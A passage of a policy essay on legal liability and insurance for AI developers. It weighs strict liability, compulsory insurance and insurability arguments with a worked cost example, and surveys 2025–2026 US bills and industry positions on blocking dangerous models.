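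A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before seeing how the system fails. This is a good answer to supporters of regulation, but a developer choosing its precautions still cannot predict what a jury will decide.

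Weil would add compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model could deploy it only with enough capital to bear the loss itself. Trout's narrow mandate would not allow that alternative. Weil worries most that developers will be unable to pay, which sufficient capital solves, but Trout believes that wealthy developers also misjudge the danger, so an outsider needs the power to refuse them.

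### Who pays for strict liability

Weil favours strict liability because it rewards developers for finding new precautions, whereas under negligence they need only follow established ones. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If the seller's liability insurance also covers their injuries, customers pay for that too, through higher prices. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, helps to draft the American Law Institute's proposals on civil liability for AI as a reporter for the project.

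Suppose each customer of an AI product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $50,000 injury, which is an expected loss of $5 a year. Health insurance against this injury costs $6, because the insurer adds a loading of 20 percent to the expected loss. Strict liability then leads the seller to spend $1 per customer on a safer design, which halves the chance of injury.

| Yearly cost per customer | Without strict liability | With strict liability |
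|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Safer design | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Seller's liability insurance, with a 100% loading | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Average value of the second payout | $0.00 | −$2.50 |
| Total | $6.00 | $6.50 |

Customers are 50 cents worse off even though injuries have halved. The loading on liability insurance is high in this example because lawyers and investigators must establish who caused each injury. With a loading of 50 percent, the total would be $5.25 and customers would be better off. Geistfeld's argument therefore depends on how expensive liability insurance is and how many injuries strict liability prevents.

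Geistfeld's argument applies most strongly to ordinary accidents that injure a product's own customers. Victims of a cyberattack on a power grid may never have paid the developer anything, so they would not bear higher prices in the same way, and their own policies might exclude the loss. The argument therefore supports limiting a mandate to catastrophes, as Trout's narrow mandate does, more than it supports rejecting strict liability for catastrophes.

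### Current bills and developers' positions

Insurers pay only what the law makes their customers owe, and American politicians have not settled what AI developers should owe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the harm. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be.

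The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn, and would allow strict liability claims. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission. But a deployer could ask the court to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A deployer that used a poorly funded start-up's model would therefore keep more of the risk, and its insurer would have a reason to check the developer's finances.

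The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. This would help past victims, but it cannot make developers more careful about models they have already released. Insurers that set their premiums under the old rules could also face claims they had not priced in, which might make them quicker to exclude AI from other policies.

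Other proposals would widen liability further. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants both civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Insurers generally cannot pay criminal penalties, so insurance would not reduce the deterrent effect of those penalties as it can for damages.

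Some policymakers would reduce developers' liability in return for better conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that give companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. An immune developer would have little liability to insure, so auditors would have to provide the scrutiny that supporters of compulsory insurance expect from insurers. Unlike insurers, the auditors would not have to pay for losses when they misjudged a developer's risk.

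Several drafts combine a duty of care with direct government control. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A separate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would make both developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, focuses on transparency and audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

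Liability could still matter where government control is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which a federal body must test models before release but cannot block them. If the body misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute treats liability for severe harm as the backstop, but calls it the hardest part of the framework to define.

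In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By October the company had given lawmakers its own draft bill on AI safety and security (Ghaffary, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

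Under a mandate, insurers could block a model by refusing to cover it. A government power to block models would have the same effect, and the government could use it even when no insurer was willing to sell a policy. But developers would pay for the risks of the models the government allowed only if they also faced liability or a fee like the one Trout proposes.
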